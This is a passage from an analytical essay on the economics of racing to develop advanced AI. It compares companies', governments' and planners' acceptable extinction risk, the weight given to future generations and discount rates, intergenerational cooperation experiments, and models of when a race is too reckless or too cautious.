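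### Decision-makers would die too

So far the companies have counted only their market value, but the people who run them would also die in a catastrophe. If those people decide strictly on behalf of shareholders, this makes little difference. A company with 10,000 employees that counted all their lives at the American value would add $142 billion, or about 8%, to its possible loss. If all three companies in Gan's race did this, the hurdle for a month's delay would fall from 8.25% to 7.6% and the risk from 75% to about 71%.

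The effect is much larger if executives decide according to their own interests. If fear of death doubles what each company's leaders feel they would lose, the racing hurdle halves and the risk falls to about 45%. If it makes their possible loss ten times as large, the risk falls to about 13%. Self-preservation could close from a small part of the probability gap to more than four fifths of it, depending on how much leaders value their lives relative to winning.

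In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) suggested that entrepreneurs might resemble the planner in his earlier model who accepted a one-in-three risk of extinction. If so, company leaders could accept a far higher risk for themselves than their customers would choose.

Even leaders with ordinary attitudes to risk can race. Both teams in Currie's race give full weight to their own survival, but neither counts the other team's survival, so the risk ends up far above the level a social planner would choose.

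Mistaken beliefs can also weaken the fear of death. Shulman and Thornley point to a winner's curse in which, other things being equal, the people most likely to deploy a dangerous technology are those who underestimate its dangers most. They would take precautions for their own sake if they knew the true risk.

### Concern for other people

Even slight concern for outsiders could change a company's choices, as it would change A's. If the public stands to lose $9,000 trillion, a company worth $1.75 trillion would double the loss it counts by giving other people's losses 0.02% of the weight it gives its own. A weight of less than 0.2% would multiply the loss it counts by ten. If all the companies in Gan's race were this concerned, the risk would again fall to 45% or 13%.

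One caring company achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. Gan finds that if one company slows to the jointly best pace and the other two respond in their own interest, those two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the rule.

Caring more about the public can also make a company race harder if it thinks its own AI will be safer than its rivals'. As Jones described this reasoning to Gilson, a company believes that whatever is going to happen will happen even if it slows down, but that if it stays in the race, "maybe I'm safer than the other people." Several companies can believe this, though they can't all be right. To predict whether executives will slow down, we therefore need to know whose technology they trust as well as whether they care about humanity.

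### Governments

A government represents far more people than a company does. At $14.2 million each, American lives are worth about $4,700 trillion, more than 900 times the value of the three companies. In Gan's model, an American government that counted these lives and controlled all three companies would choose almost the same risk as a planner for the whole world, about 2.7%. Counting foreign lives as well would therefore hardly change the best pace for a race within one country.

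The result is different when governments race each other, because they may value winning for reasons other than profit. Suppose two states follow Gan's model, each adds half of the hazard, and neither loses anything by waiting except its chance of winning. If winning is worth a tenth of everything a losing state would keep, including its citizens' lives, the risk in the race is about 7%. If winning is worth as much as everything the loser would keep, the risk is about 30%. A planner acting for both states would again accept a risk of about 2.7%.

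A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth should be careful, even if it considers only its own citizens. A government that thinks defeat would mean conquest might take very large risks on its citizens' behalf. Representing the public therefore closes most of the gap in the first case but not in the second. It closes less in practice if governments don't weigh risks this way, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even counting only the benefits to its own citizens.

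### Countries outside the race

If the United States and China are the only countries racing, about four fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. A catastrophe would kill them along with the contestants, but the profits from success would go mainly to shareholders, and the taxes on those profits mainly to the racing countries' governments.

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but their lives account for about a fifth of the total value at stake when we adjust the value of a life for income. The 0.1-point reduction in risk that was worth $646 billion to them would therefore be worth about $3 trillion to the world. Shulman and Thornley describe a programme that would achieve this reduction for $1 trillion. That is more than it would be worth to Americans, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

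Jones's argument that poorer people would risk more for growth assumes that they share in it. In his earlier model, with γ at 2 and AI adding 1% a year to the risk of extinction, people in a country with half the American level of consumption would accept a total risk of about 11% if their own consumption grew by 7% a year. If AI brought them growth of only 3% a year, they would accept about 4%, and at 2.5% or less they would want AI stopped immediately.

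History offers some hope that the growth would spread. Currie points out that Japan, which lost the Second World War, had reached about 77% of American income per person by 1980. But Japan became an American ally and trading partner, and a country with no part in the race would have little power to insist on similar treatment.

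## How much of the loss falls on future generations?

A catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would also prevent all later births. The people who would otherwise have lived are outsiders too. They bear almost the whole loss on some moral views and none on others, because on those views someone who is never born can't lose anything.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the death of the last 1% might cut off nearly all of human history.

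He was right about most people. The British Psychological Society describes a study that put versions of the comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. One group compared no catastrophe, the death of 80% of the population and the death of 100%. Fewer than a quarter of that group thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. That allows at least 10^16 lives, about 1.2 million times the number of people now alive. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Carl Sagan and Richard Turco, quoted in *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction*, assumed that humanity would last only 10 million years, like a typical successful species, and still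 concluded that extinction would be something like a million times worse than the direct effects of a nuclear war. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, writes of "millions of future generations".

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to price extinction for cost-benefit analysis and got a much smaller figure. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Parson (2007) reports that Posner put the cost of a physics accident that destroyed the Earth at $600 trillion. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, even if later generations count for nothing. Yet Posner valued the deaths of 100 million Americans in a biological attack at $700 trillion, so on his figures the attack would be worse than the destruction of the Earth. Parson criticises him for applying his method unevenly. Parson also disagrees with Parfit, placing the important line at the destruction of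 advanced civilisation rather than the death of the last survivors.

### What the argument assumes

Future people are the main victims of extinction only if humanity would otherwise have lasted a long time, and the main objection is that something else might soon have killed everyone anyway. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a year after the race, humanity could expect to last only another 100 years, or 1,000 years at 0.1%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the Stern Review of the economics of climate change used 0.1%, which implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century. For humanity to expect Bostrom's billion years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a billion, so his argument works best if the present danger is temporary.

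Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, conclude that when the risk of extinction is lasting, a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it. In their model, people who care only about themselves discount the future by their own yearly chance of death plus the yearly chance of extinction. People who care equally about all their descendants discount it only by the chance of extinction, as long as births replace deaths. Suppose the average life is 80 years and the extinction risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year. The expected horizon shrinks from 74 years to 44 for a selfish person, and from 1,000 years to 100 for someone who cares equally about all their descendants.

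That conclusion holds for a danger that continues whatever people do now, but not for one that passes once the race is over. Reducing the risk of such a race by one percentage point preserves, in expectation, 1% of the value of everything that would come afterwards, whether the race's total risk is 10% or 75%.

The size of the loss also depends on how good future lives are. Bostrom assumes that they are usually good on balance, but a long future might contain a lot of suffering. If the average future life were a tenth as good as he supposes, the loss would be a tenth as large, and if it were bad on balance, extinction would prevent more harm than good.

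A more basic premise is that adding a good life makes the world better. The usual objection is that never existing isn't worse for anyone, since there is nobody to be worse off. Parfit accepts this but replies that starting to exist can still be good for the person who does. If people benefit from being saved just after their lives begin, he sees no need to deny that they also benefited from starting to live. But his reply supports the premise only if we count benefits to people who would not otherwise exist, and many people don't.

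Finally, the value of these lives has to keep adding up as their number grows. Parfit considered the view that happy lives add no more value once there are enough at any one time, say ten billion, but found it hard to combine with the belief that suffering always matters. Suppose that one person in every ten billion has a life of terrible suffering. If ten billion people live in each of many centuries, the happiness in each century outweighs the suffering. If all the same people live in a single century, the value of their happiness reaches its limit but the suffering still counts in full, so the same lives become a disaster. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion. Even if the value of each period were limited, extinction would still remove the value of every later period.

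### Discounting later lives

Suppose the population is steady at P and everyone lives for 80 years. P/80 people are then born each year. If a planner gives a birth t years from now a weight of e^(−dt), where d is the yearly discount rate, all future births together have a weight of

(P/80) × (1/d) = P/(80d).

The next table compares this with the weight of the people now alive, counting each lost birth as equal to one death.

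| Discount rate (d) | Weight of future births, relative to people now alive | Future people's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3% | 0.42 | 29% |
| 1% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 93% |
| 0.01% | 125 | 99% |

Counting years of life instead of lives would roughly double the middle column, because people now alive have already lived half their lives on average. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. If births fell by 0.9% a year, a discount rate of 0.1% would give a weight of 1.25, the same as a 1% rate in a steady population.

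Parfit's comparison of the two wars can therefore hold even if the future is discounted. If the survivors of the 99% war restored the population at once, the last 1% of deaths would be a greater loss than the first 99% at any discount rate below about 1.3%, but a smaller loss at the 3% that Posner used.

### Reasons that apply to money but not to lives

Economists have good reasons to discount money. At a return of 3% a year, $1,000 invested today grows to about $19,000 in a century. Setting aside $1,000 now therefore covers a future cost of $19,000, but we can't invest lives this way. Parfit gives the example of birth defects that a policy might cause in 20 years. Compensating for these defects would require setting aside less money now than compensating for defects next year, but this matters only if somebody will pay the compensation, and a later defect is no less bad for the child.

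People may also be richer in the future, and an extra $1,000 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. This is a reason to discount their money, but it doesn't show that their lives are worth less to them. Some people think benefits to the better-off matter less morally, but that is a reason to discount benefits to later generations only if they turn out to be better off.

Uncertainty applies to lives as well as goods. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, we should give the lives that depend on its survival 90% of their full weight. But this discount should follow the probabilities, which needn't fall by the same percentage each year, and it shouldn't apply to a death we know will happen.

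Parfit rejects three other arguments for a constant discount rate. Even if most voters care less about the distant future, they can be wrong. No generation should have to make unlimited sacrifices, but this doesn't justify preventing a small catastrophe soon instead of a large one later if both would take the same sacrifice. We may owe more to our own children than to strangers, but this special concern shouldn't fall towards zero for remote descendants, and it doesn't excuse causing grave harm. For example, a government shouldn't protect its own citizens from nuclear fallout by moving its tests to the Indian Ocean, where the fallout would kill foreigners.

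At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. Parfit's figure of a billion is too high. Rates of 3% or 5% are based mostly on investment returns and rising incomes, so they are hard to defend for discounting lives. If the only reason to discount is the Stern Review's 0.1% chance of extinction each year, future people bear about 93% of the loss, assuming a lost birth counts as much as a death.

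### How much does a lost birth count?

A total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a future life counts as much as a present one of the same quality. If only existing people count, lost births carry no weight and the whole loss falls on the living. Many people's intuitions lie somewhere in between. The table shows how future people's share of the loss depends on the view chosen.

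| Weight of a lost birth, relative to a death | Share with 10^16 future lives, no discounting | Share at a discount rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9999% | 93% |
| One thousandth | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% |

Without discounting, future people account for most of the loss if the future is long enough, even if each is given very little weight, but discounting can reduce their share to almost nothing. Someone who thinks lost births matter a little therefore has to choose both a discount rate and a length for the future to say how large the loss is.

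Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position on which extinction, other things equal, makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, we should do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Lost births therefore carry no weight, but if humanity survived a catastrophe under the permanent control of hostile AI, the suffering of people born afterwards would count.

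It is hard to say that a catastrophe harms the people born after it. A large disruption changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born afterwards would mostly be different from those who would have been born without it. If their lives were still worth living, the catastrophe would be worse for none of them, although their lives would be much worse than other people's could have been. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He thought there must be an objection to choices that lead to such outcomes, but he couldn't find the principle that explained it. A planner who counts only harms to particular people may therefore ignore much of the damage that a catastrophe would do to later generations, as well as the loss from extinction.

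Other reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the number of births. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, but in that case others will outlive them. Some philosophers value the continuation of science, art and the search for justice. Bostrom quotes Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. If the end of that project were as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, it would add as much to the total loss as those deaths do, however many people would otherwise have been born.

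### A much larger stake needs only a little more precaution

In the free-riding example, a planner who faces a total loss of L chooses precaution X to minimise L × e^(−X) + X, which gives X = ln L. Multiplying the loss by a million therefore raises the best level of precaution by ln(1,000,000), or about 14 units.

The version with outsiders had three contestants who would each lose 100 and outsiders who would lose 100,000 in total. Suppose these are all the people now alive. The contestants still spend 4.6 on precaution and accept a 1% risk, because future people don't enter their payoffs.

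| Who counts | Total loss relative to the living | Planner's precaution | Planner's risk | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the living | 1 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 80 |
| Future births at 1% | 2.25 | 12.3 | 1 in 230,000 | 170 |
| Future births at 0.1% | 13.5 | 14.1 | 1 in 1.4 million | 900 |
| Future births at 0.01% | 126 | 16.4 | 1 in 13 million | 7,300 |
| A million times the living | 1 million | 25.3 | 1 in 100 billion | 38 million |

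The probability gap is about 1 percentage point in every row, because the planner who counts only the living already removes nearly all the risk. But the welfare loss rises from about 1,000 in the first row to about a billion in the last. The assumed size of the future therefore has a large effect on how bad the race is and a much smaller effect on how much precaution would be best.

Even a far larger future would make little difference. In remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh cites an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. That is about 10^29 lives, 10 trillion times Bostrom's 10^16, but it would add only another 30 units of precaution.

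These results assume that each unit of precaution removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the risk were 1/(1 + X) instead, each additional unit would remove a smaller proportion, and the planner's best level of precaution would rise with the square root of the loss. A million-fold increase in the loss would raise that level from about 316 units to 317,000.

Safety research in Gan's model comes close to the first assumption, since each month of it lowers all later hazard by about 8%. Fourteen units would take a little over 13 years. But no slowdown can remove the 2.7% risk from AI already in use at the start, so counting future generations would add years to the planner's delay but leave the probability gap at about 72 percentage points.

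The planner's choice also depends on what else the money could do. If money spent on precaution would otherwise have brought benefits that last just as long, counting future generations raises the cost of precaution along with the stake, and the best level of precaution might not change. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, use standard population models to show that some other interventions also bring lasting benefits and are at least as cost-effective as reducing the risk of extinction. Later generations might also gain from the technology itself, which is why counting them doesn't change the planner's stopping rule in Jones's simplest model.

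People might not accept even fourteen units if each one were expensive. In the last row of the table, the planner buys precaution until another unit would reduce the risk by only about one in 100 billion. Shulman and Thornley object that if a government treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important, it would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They think voters would reject such a policy because most people have limited concern for future generations. This argument is about what a democracy can do, and doesn't settle whether the voters would be right.

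### A public good that its beneficiaries can't pay for

Bostrom calls protection from extinction a public good across all generations. Anyone who provides it protects people who haven't been born yet and can't be asked to contribute. He thinks they would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more care, if such a trade were possible.

Even a world government would therefore not close the whole gap if it counted only the harm to people now alive. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it would count about 7% of the total loss. A company that counted 1/5,000 of the harm to the living, as in the estimate for a company worth $1.75 trillion, would count about 1/68,000 of the total loss.

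People sometimes give things up for those who come later. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Cooperating with the future*, using an online game in which successive groups of five players, called generations, shared a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20 units. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five generations on average.

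Purely selfish players would each take 20 units, and the first generation would get all 100. If every generation took 50, all generations together would get 250 on average. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.5, although no generation would gain from its own restraint.

When players chose individually, 68% took their fair share of 10 units or less, but the minority who took more emptied most of the pools. Of the 18 pools that could have passed to a second generation, only four survived the first. Two were still full for the third generation and none for the fourth.

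In another version, each player voted for an amount to take, and everyone received the median. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. A selfish player would still have voted to take everything, so the vote worked only because most players weren't selfish.

A rough calculation shows why voting made such a difference. If 68% of players are restrained and groups form at random, all five members are restrained about 15% of the time, but at least three are restrained 81% of the time. Letting the majority decide would therefore save most pools even if nobody's attitude changed. Attitudes seem to have changed too, since 88% of players proposed 10 units or less when there was a vote. At that rate, a majority is restrained almost 99% of the time. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the vote reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared that others wouldn't.

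Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, and 1.5% did when it bound only three. An agreement among most contestants in a race could fail for the same reason if the least careful one stayed outside it.

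Full voting also worked less well when sustaining the pool required more restraint. Each 10-point cut in the share of the pool that a generation could safely take lowered pool survival by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for each 10-point cut in the chance of another generation.

Later experiments tried other remedies. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), groups could pay for a benefit that only later groups would receive. They seldom raised enough when members couldn't punish each other, and punishment only partly solved this. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that giving players a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves increased cooperation, except when they also heard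 recordings of people chatting. The recordings may have made the group seem larger and their own stake smaller.

*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, in which groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member was assigned to speak for future generations. It also reports that Sherstyuk and colleagues found shared long-term harms harder to control when decision-makers replaced one another than when the same ones stayed on indefinitely.

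In all these games, the later players would exist whatever the earlier ones did. The experiments therefore test whether people will avoid harming those who come after them, not whether they think it matters that anyone comes after them. The sacrifices were also small. Hauser's players could earn at most a dollar, and none of them had to let a rival win.

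## When does the gap vanish or reverse?

A race isn't always too reckless. When a contestant speeds up slightly, part of its gain comes out of its rivals' winnings, and part of the added risk falls on other people. But other people may also benefit from getting the technology sooner. Compared with a planner who counts everyone, the contestant's incentive to speed up is too strong by

winnings taken from rivals + added harm to others − added benefit to others.

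If a contestant takes 3 from its rivals and adds an expected harm of 5 to others, it imposes a total loss of 8. Its incentive is then too strong when others gain 2, right when they gain 8 and too weak when they gain 20. The gap can therefore vanish either because prize-stealing and the hazard externality disappear or because benefits to other people offset them.

### A large lead

In Currie's race between two teams, the follower can win only by using AI for longer than the leader, and longer use is more dangerous. A leader that is far enough ahead can stop using AI when Jones's planner would and still win.

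Let Δ be the leader's head start in years of AI use, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and b the fraction of the winner's consumption that the loser goes without. Overtaking the leader multiplies the follower's chance of survival by e^(−δΔ). If welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption, the follower gives up once

v × (1 − e^(−δΔ)) ≥ −ln(1 − b),

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The left side is the cost of the extra risk, and the right side is what the follower loses by coming second. Because v rises as AI makes people richer, the leader can always deter the follower by using AI for long enough. Jones's planner stops when v reaches g/δ, where g is the growth rate with AI. The race is therefore efficient if the follower has already given up by then:

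g/δ ≥ −ln(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−δΔ)).

With growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and a loser who gets 70% of the winner's consumption, the leader needs a head start of 3.6 years for the gap to vanish. With half that head start, v has to reach 20 instead of 10, so the leader uses AI for 139 years instead of 40. Consumption then grows about a million-fold instead of 55-fold, and the chance of survival is 25% instead of 67%. (The draft misprints these chances as 0.25% and 0.67%.) The required head start falls to 1.1 years if the loser gets 90% of the winner's consumption, and rises to 7.2 years if the loser gets half.

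These figures treat the follower's extra years of AI use as pure risk. That is correct if the follower starts out poorer and the extra years only raise its consumption to the leader's level. In the main version of the model, however, both teams start equally rich, and the winner's consumption grows with every year it uses AI. A follower that overtook the leader would then be richer but also face more danger. Near the planner's stopping point these two effects almost cancel, so a small head start does not deter the follower. The last column of the table corrects for this.

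| Leader's head start (years of AI use) | Risk by Currie's formula | Risk if both teams start equally rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 1.8 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 33% | 72% |
| 10 | 33% | 52% |
| 20 | 33% | 39% |
| 30 | 33% | 33% |

With the correction, the gap vanishes only at a head start of about 29 years, which at 10% growth would make people 19 times richer. By Currie's formula, a head start that made them 1.4 times richer would be enough. A large lead helps in both versions, but the lead needed for an efficient race could be far larger than the draft suggests. Even an efficient race carries a 33% risk, because this planner accepts that much.

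A more dangerous technology can also close the gap. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 3% lowers the total risk from 75% to 21%, by Currie's formula with a head start of 1.8 years. Above a yearly risk of about 3.4%, neither team uses AI, and the planner wouldn't either.

In Currie's second model, teams spend money on both safety and capabilities. The leader can deter the follower by spending more on capabilities, which makes overtaking more expensive, or more on safety, which makes losing more acceptable to the follower. Teams can spend more on both than the planner would, yet the risk is still higher than it would be under the planner. High spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that teams are taking enough precaution.

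### Restraint that rivals can see

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far two such firms would go if each could see what the other did.

In the model, both firms develop their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only the more advanced technology creates danger, and only while its owner is still developing it. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

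If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the more advanced technology always ends up between two limits. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it expected its rival to go no further. If one firm stops there, the other immediately stops too. Both firms know this, so neither goes past that point.

The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Fudenberg and Koh call this a monopolist's choice. It differs from a planner's choice because the firm may still gain by taking customers from its lagging rival, and because it ignores the rival's losses and harm to outsiders.

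In one of their examples, revenue grows by 0.3 per period of development, and a one-period lead gives a firm 2.7 times its rival's market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 per period and rises by about half each period. The joint optimum in the table is the stopping point that maximises the two firms' combined profits.

| Stopping point | Periods of development | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 1.0 | 22% |
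| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

Perfect visibility prevents an endless race here, but it leaves a gap of 22 to 56 percentage points. If better technology did not shift market shares, all three stopping points would coincide, so the gap between the firms' stopping point and their joint optimum would vanish.

The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the technology stayed dangerous, stopping would protect the firms only from further increases in the hazard. A severe but constant hazard would then not stop the race, and firms already in great danger would have little left to protect. The limit can also fail if firms can start again after stopping, because the threat of a new race might support either earlier restraint or a longer race.

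### Slow news and distrust

When news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, with time measured in years, firms discount profits at 10% a year. A year of development raises a firm's own profit by about 65% and lowers its rival's by about 22%. If both firms keep racing, a catastrophe occurs after one year on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. The cutoff is this high because stopping together is worth over eight times as much to each firm as racing. If a catastrophe took 20 months on average instead of a year, the cutoff would fall to seven years. When detection is fast, every equilibrium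 ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second. The firms can therefore overshoot the upper limit, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the detection time.

Distrust between firms can do more harm than slow detection. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be an irrational type that never stops. In the one-year example, with an average detection time of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational.

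| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Racing forever becomes unlikely if both firms are rational |

If the chance of rationality is 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4% of the time. These trust requirements are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If a catastrophe took 20 months on average, every equilibrium would be a race to catastrophe unless the chance of rationality was at least 38%. A rational rival could cause the same problem if it believed its technology was harmless, because it wouldn't stop racing.

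Faster detection can even make it harder for the firms to stop. A firm might keep racing until it is sure the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this strategy more attractive. In the one-year example with trust at about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together if detection takes more than 28 months on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, no equilibrium includes a stop. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect the other to respond quickly.

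### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, allows firms to slow down and speed up again, and the hazard appears only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means both firms end up advancing together at the same speed as safety.

Let z be the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − z)(α − β). If one firm switches from pacing to racing while its rival's speed stays fixed, its own profit grows faster by (1 − z)α. These two gains determine whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium.

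| Hazard when ahead of safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − z)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two gains | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − z)α | Pacing |

If the hazard rises with the distance from safety, the paper replaces it with an equivalent constant hazard. In the first row, both firms are better off racing, so a planner who counted only their profits and had to choose between racing and pacing would let them race. In the last row, this planner would choose pacing, as the firms do. The gap between the firms' choice and the planner's exists only in the middle row, and only if the firms settle on racing. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety moves at half of top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine tenths of top speed.

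In the middle row, the gap can be very large for outsiders even when the firms lose little. If the hazard is 0.9, safety moves at half speed and the firms discount profits at a rate of 3 per period, racing costs each firm only 14% of what pacing would earn it. But racing is certain to end in a catastrophe eventually, while pacing carries no risk.

Pacing can also be too careful from the firms' point of view. For some values in the middle row, if the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Outsiders who would lose heavily in a catastrophe might still prefer the firms to keep pacing.

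Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. With the numbers above, a race would last 1.1 periods on average. Pacing is then an equilibrium only if firms can hide new capabilities for no more than about 0.6 periods. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium no matter how long firms can hide them.

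### Publishing every finding at once

A firm that can see its rival's progress still gains by getting ahead. In Gan's model, that gain disappears if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, because they all work from the same frontier and finish together. Each then has an equal chance of the prize whatever it does, so there is no prize-stealing.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When companies work separately, a company's extra research brings forward only its own finishing date, and the company counts only a third of the hazard it adds. With a shared frontier, the same research brings every company's date forward by a third as much and adds a third as much hazard. The company then weighs earlier completion against hazard in the same proportion as the planner, so its hurdle for a month's delay falls from 8.25% to the planner's 0.25%. Full publication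 lowers the risk to 6%, the level at the joint optimum, whereas awarding the prize by lot while the companies still worked separately would leave it at 12%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. A delay before publication gives the publishing company a temporary lead. In Gan's contest, finishing three months early raises its chance of winning from 33% to about 38%. Companies can also keep some research private, which restores the reward for speed. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing safety findings, or letting inspectors monitor how much computing power goes to safety, wouldn't have the same effect, because neither puts the companies on a shared capability frontier.

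Even ideal publication would only bring the companies to their own joint optimum, which leaves out customers and the public. The result also assumes that research has no cost beyond its effect on timing and risk. If each of three companies had to pay for its own research but received only a third of the benefit, some worthwhile research would never happen. Publication could then make the race too slow instead of too fast.

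### Benefits that contestants don't capture

Innovators usually receive only a small part of the benefit they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that they kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. At that rate, an innovation that earns its maker $1 is worth about $45 to society.

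This can reverse the gap in Tan's deployment problem, where deployment costs 1 and works with probability 0.9, and two rivals each lose 100 if it fails. Nobody deploys for a prize of 1. But if the technology is worth 45 to society, the expected benefit is about 40, against a cost of 1 and an expected loss of 20 to the rivals. A planner would deploy it unless outsiders would lose more than roughly 200 in a failure.

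The balance is very different when a failure could kill everyone. If the $5 trillion value of the three leading AI companies were 2.2% of AI's total benefit, that benefit would be about $230 trillion, or about 2.5% of the $9,000 trillion used earlier to value the lives of everyone alive. A planner using these figures would give up AI entirely rather than accept an extinction risk above about 2.5%.

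Uncaptured benefits affect the best speed less than they affect whether to go ahead at all, because a catastrophe would destroy them too. In Gan's model, multiplying the value of a successful outcome by 45 leaves the planner's hurdle at 0.25% a month, because the loss from waiting and the loss from a catastrophe grow by the same factor.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom counts a different uncaptured benefit, the lives that superintelligence might save. His planner counts only existing people, and for that planner a permanent ban is too cautious unless the risk of extinction from launching exceeds 97%.

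Deaths during a delay don't necessarily make a race too slow, because the planner can usually wait. By Bostrom's count of daily deaths, at most about 0.063% of the people now alive would die during a month's delay. Used as a hurdle in Gan's model, this is less than a hundredth of the racing companies' 8.25%. A planner who cared only about those lives would stretch the takeoff to roughly seven years and accept a risk of between 3% and 4%. If the planner also discounted the future at Gan's rate, the hurdle would be 0.31%, and the planner would go only slightly faster than the companies' joint optimum.

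Deaths from delay can justify full speed when the risk is low. If full speed carried a risk of about 1%, a month's delay in Gan's model would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, which would save about as many lives as would be lost to the delay. At lower risks, contestants racing at full speed would be doing what this planner wanted. The gap would reverse only if something else held them back, such as a shortage of money or a strict regulator. A planner who counted future generations would still want them to slow down, because the deaths during a delay would be a tiny part of what extinction would destroy.

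### When risk-taking pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which players can be more careful than is best even for themselves. In each round, two players share a benefit of 4, and a player who follows safety procedures pays 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The first to finish wins a large prize. Over time, players copy those who earn more.

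When the finish is near, the prize matters most. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more per round as long as

1.5 × (1 − probability of a setback) > 1,

which holds for probabilities below 33%. Imitation leads players to be unsafe up to a probability of 78%. Below 33% they are therefore unsafe and better off for it, and above 78% they are safe and better off for that. The players take too much risk only between these two figures.

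When the finish is remote, income from each round matters most. Two safe players each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe players each earn 2 unless they suffer a setback, so both do better being unsafe when the probability of a setback is below 50%. Yet when that probability is above 25%, imitation favours players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move over players who are always unsafe. A population of these copying players stays safe. At a probability of 40%, each earns 1 per round but could expect 1.2 if all were unsafe, so the gap has reversed.

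This reversal depends on who suffers the setback. In the main model it hits only the unsafe player, and a player who copies an unsafe opponent escapes it despite making the same unsafe moves. When Han and colleagues let the setback wipe out the other player's earnings too, the 25% cutoff rises to 50% and the reversal disappears.

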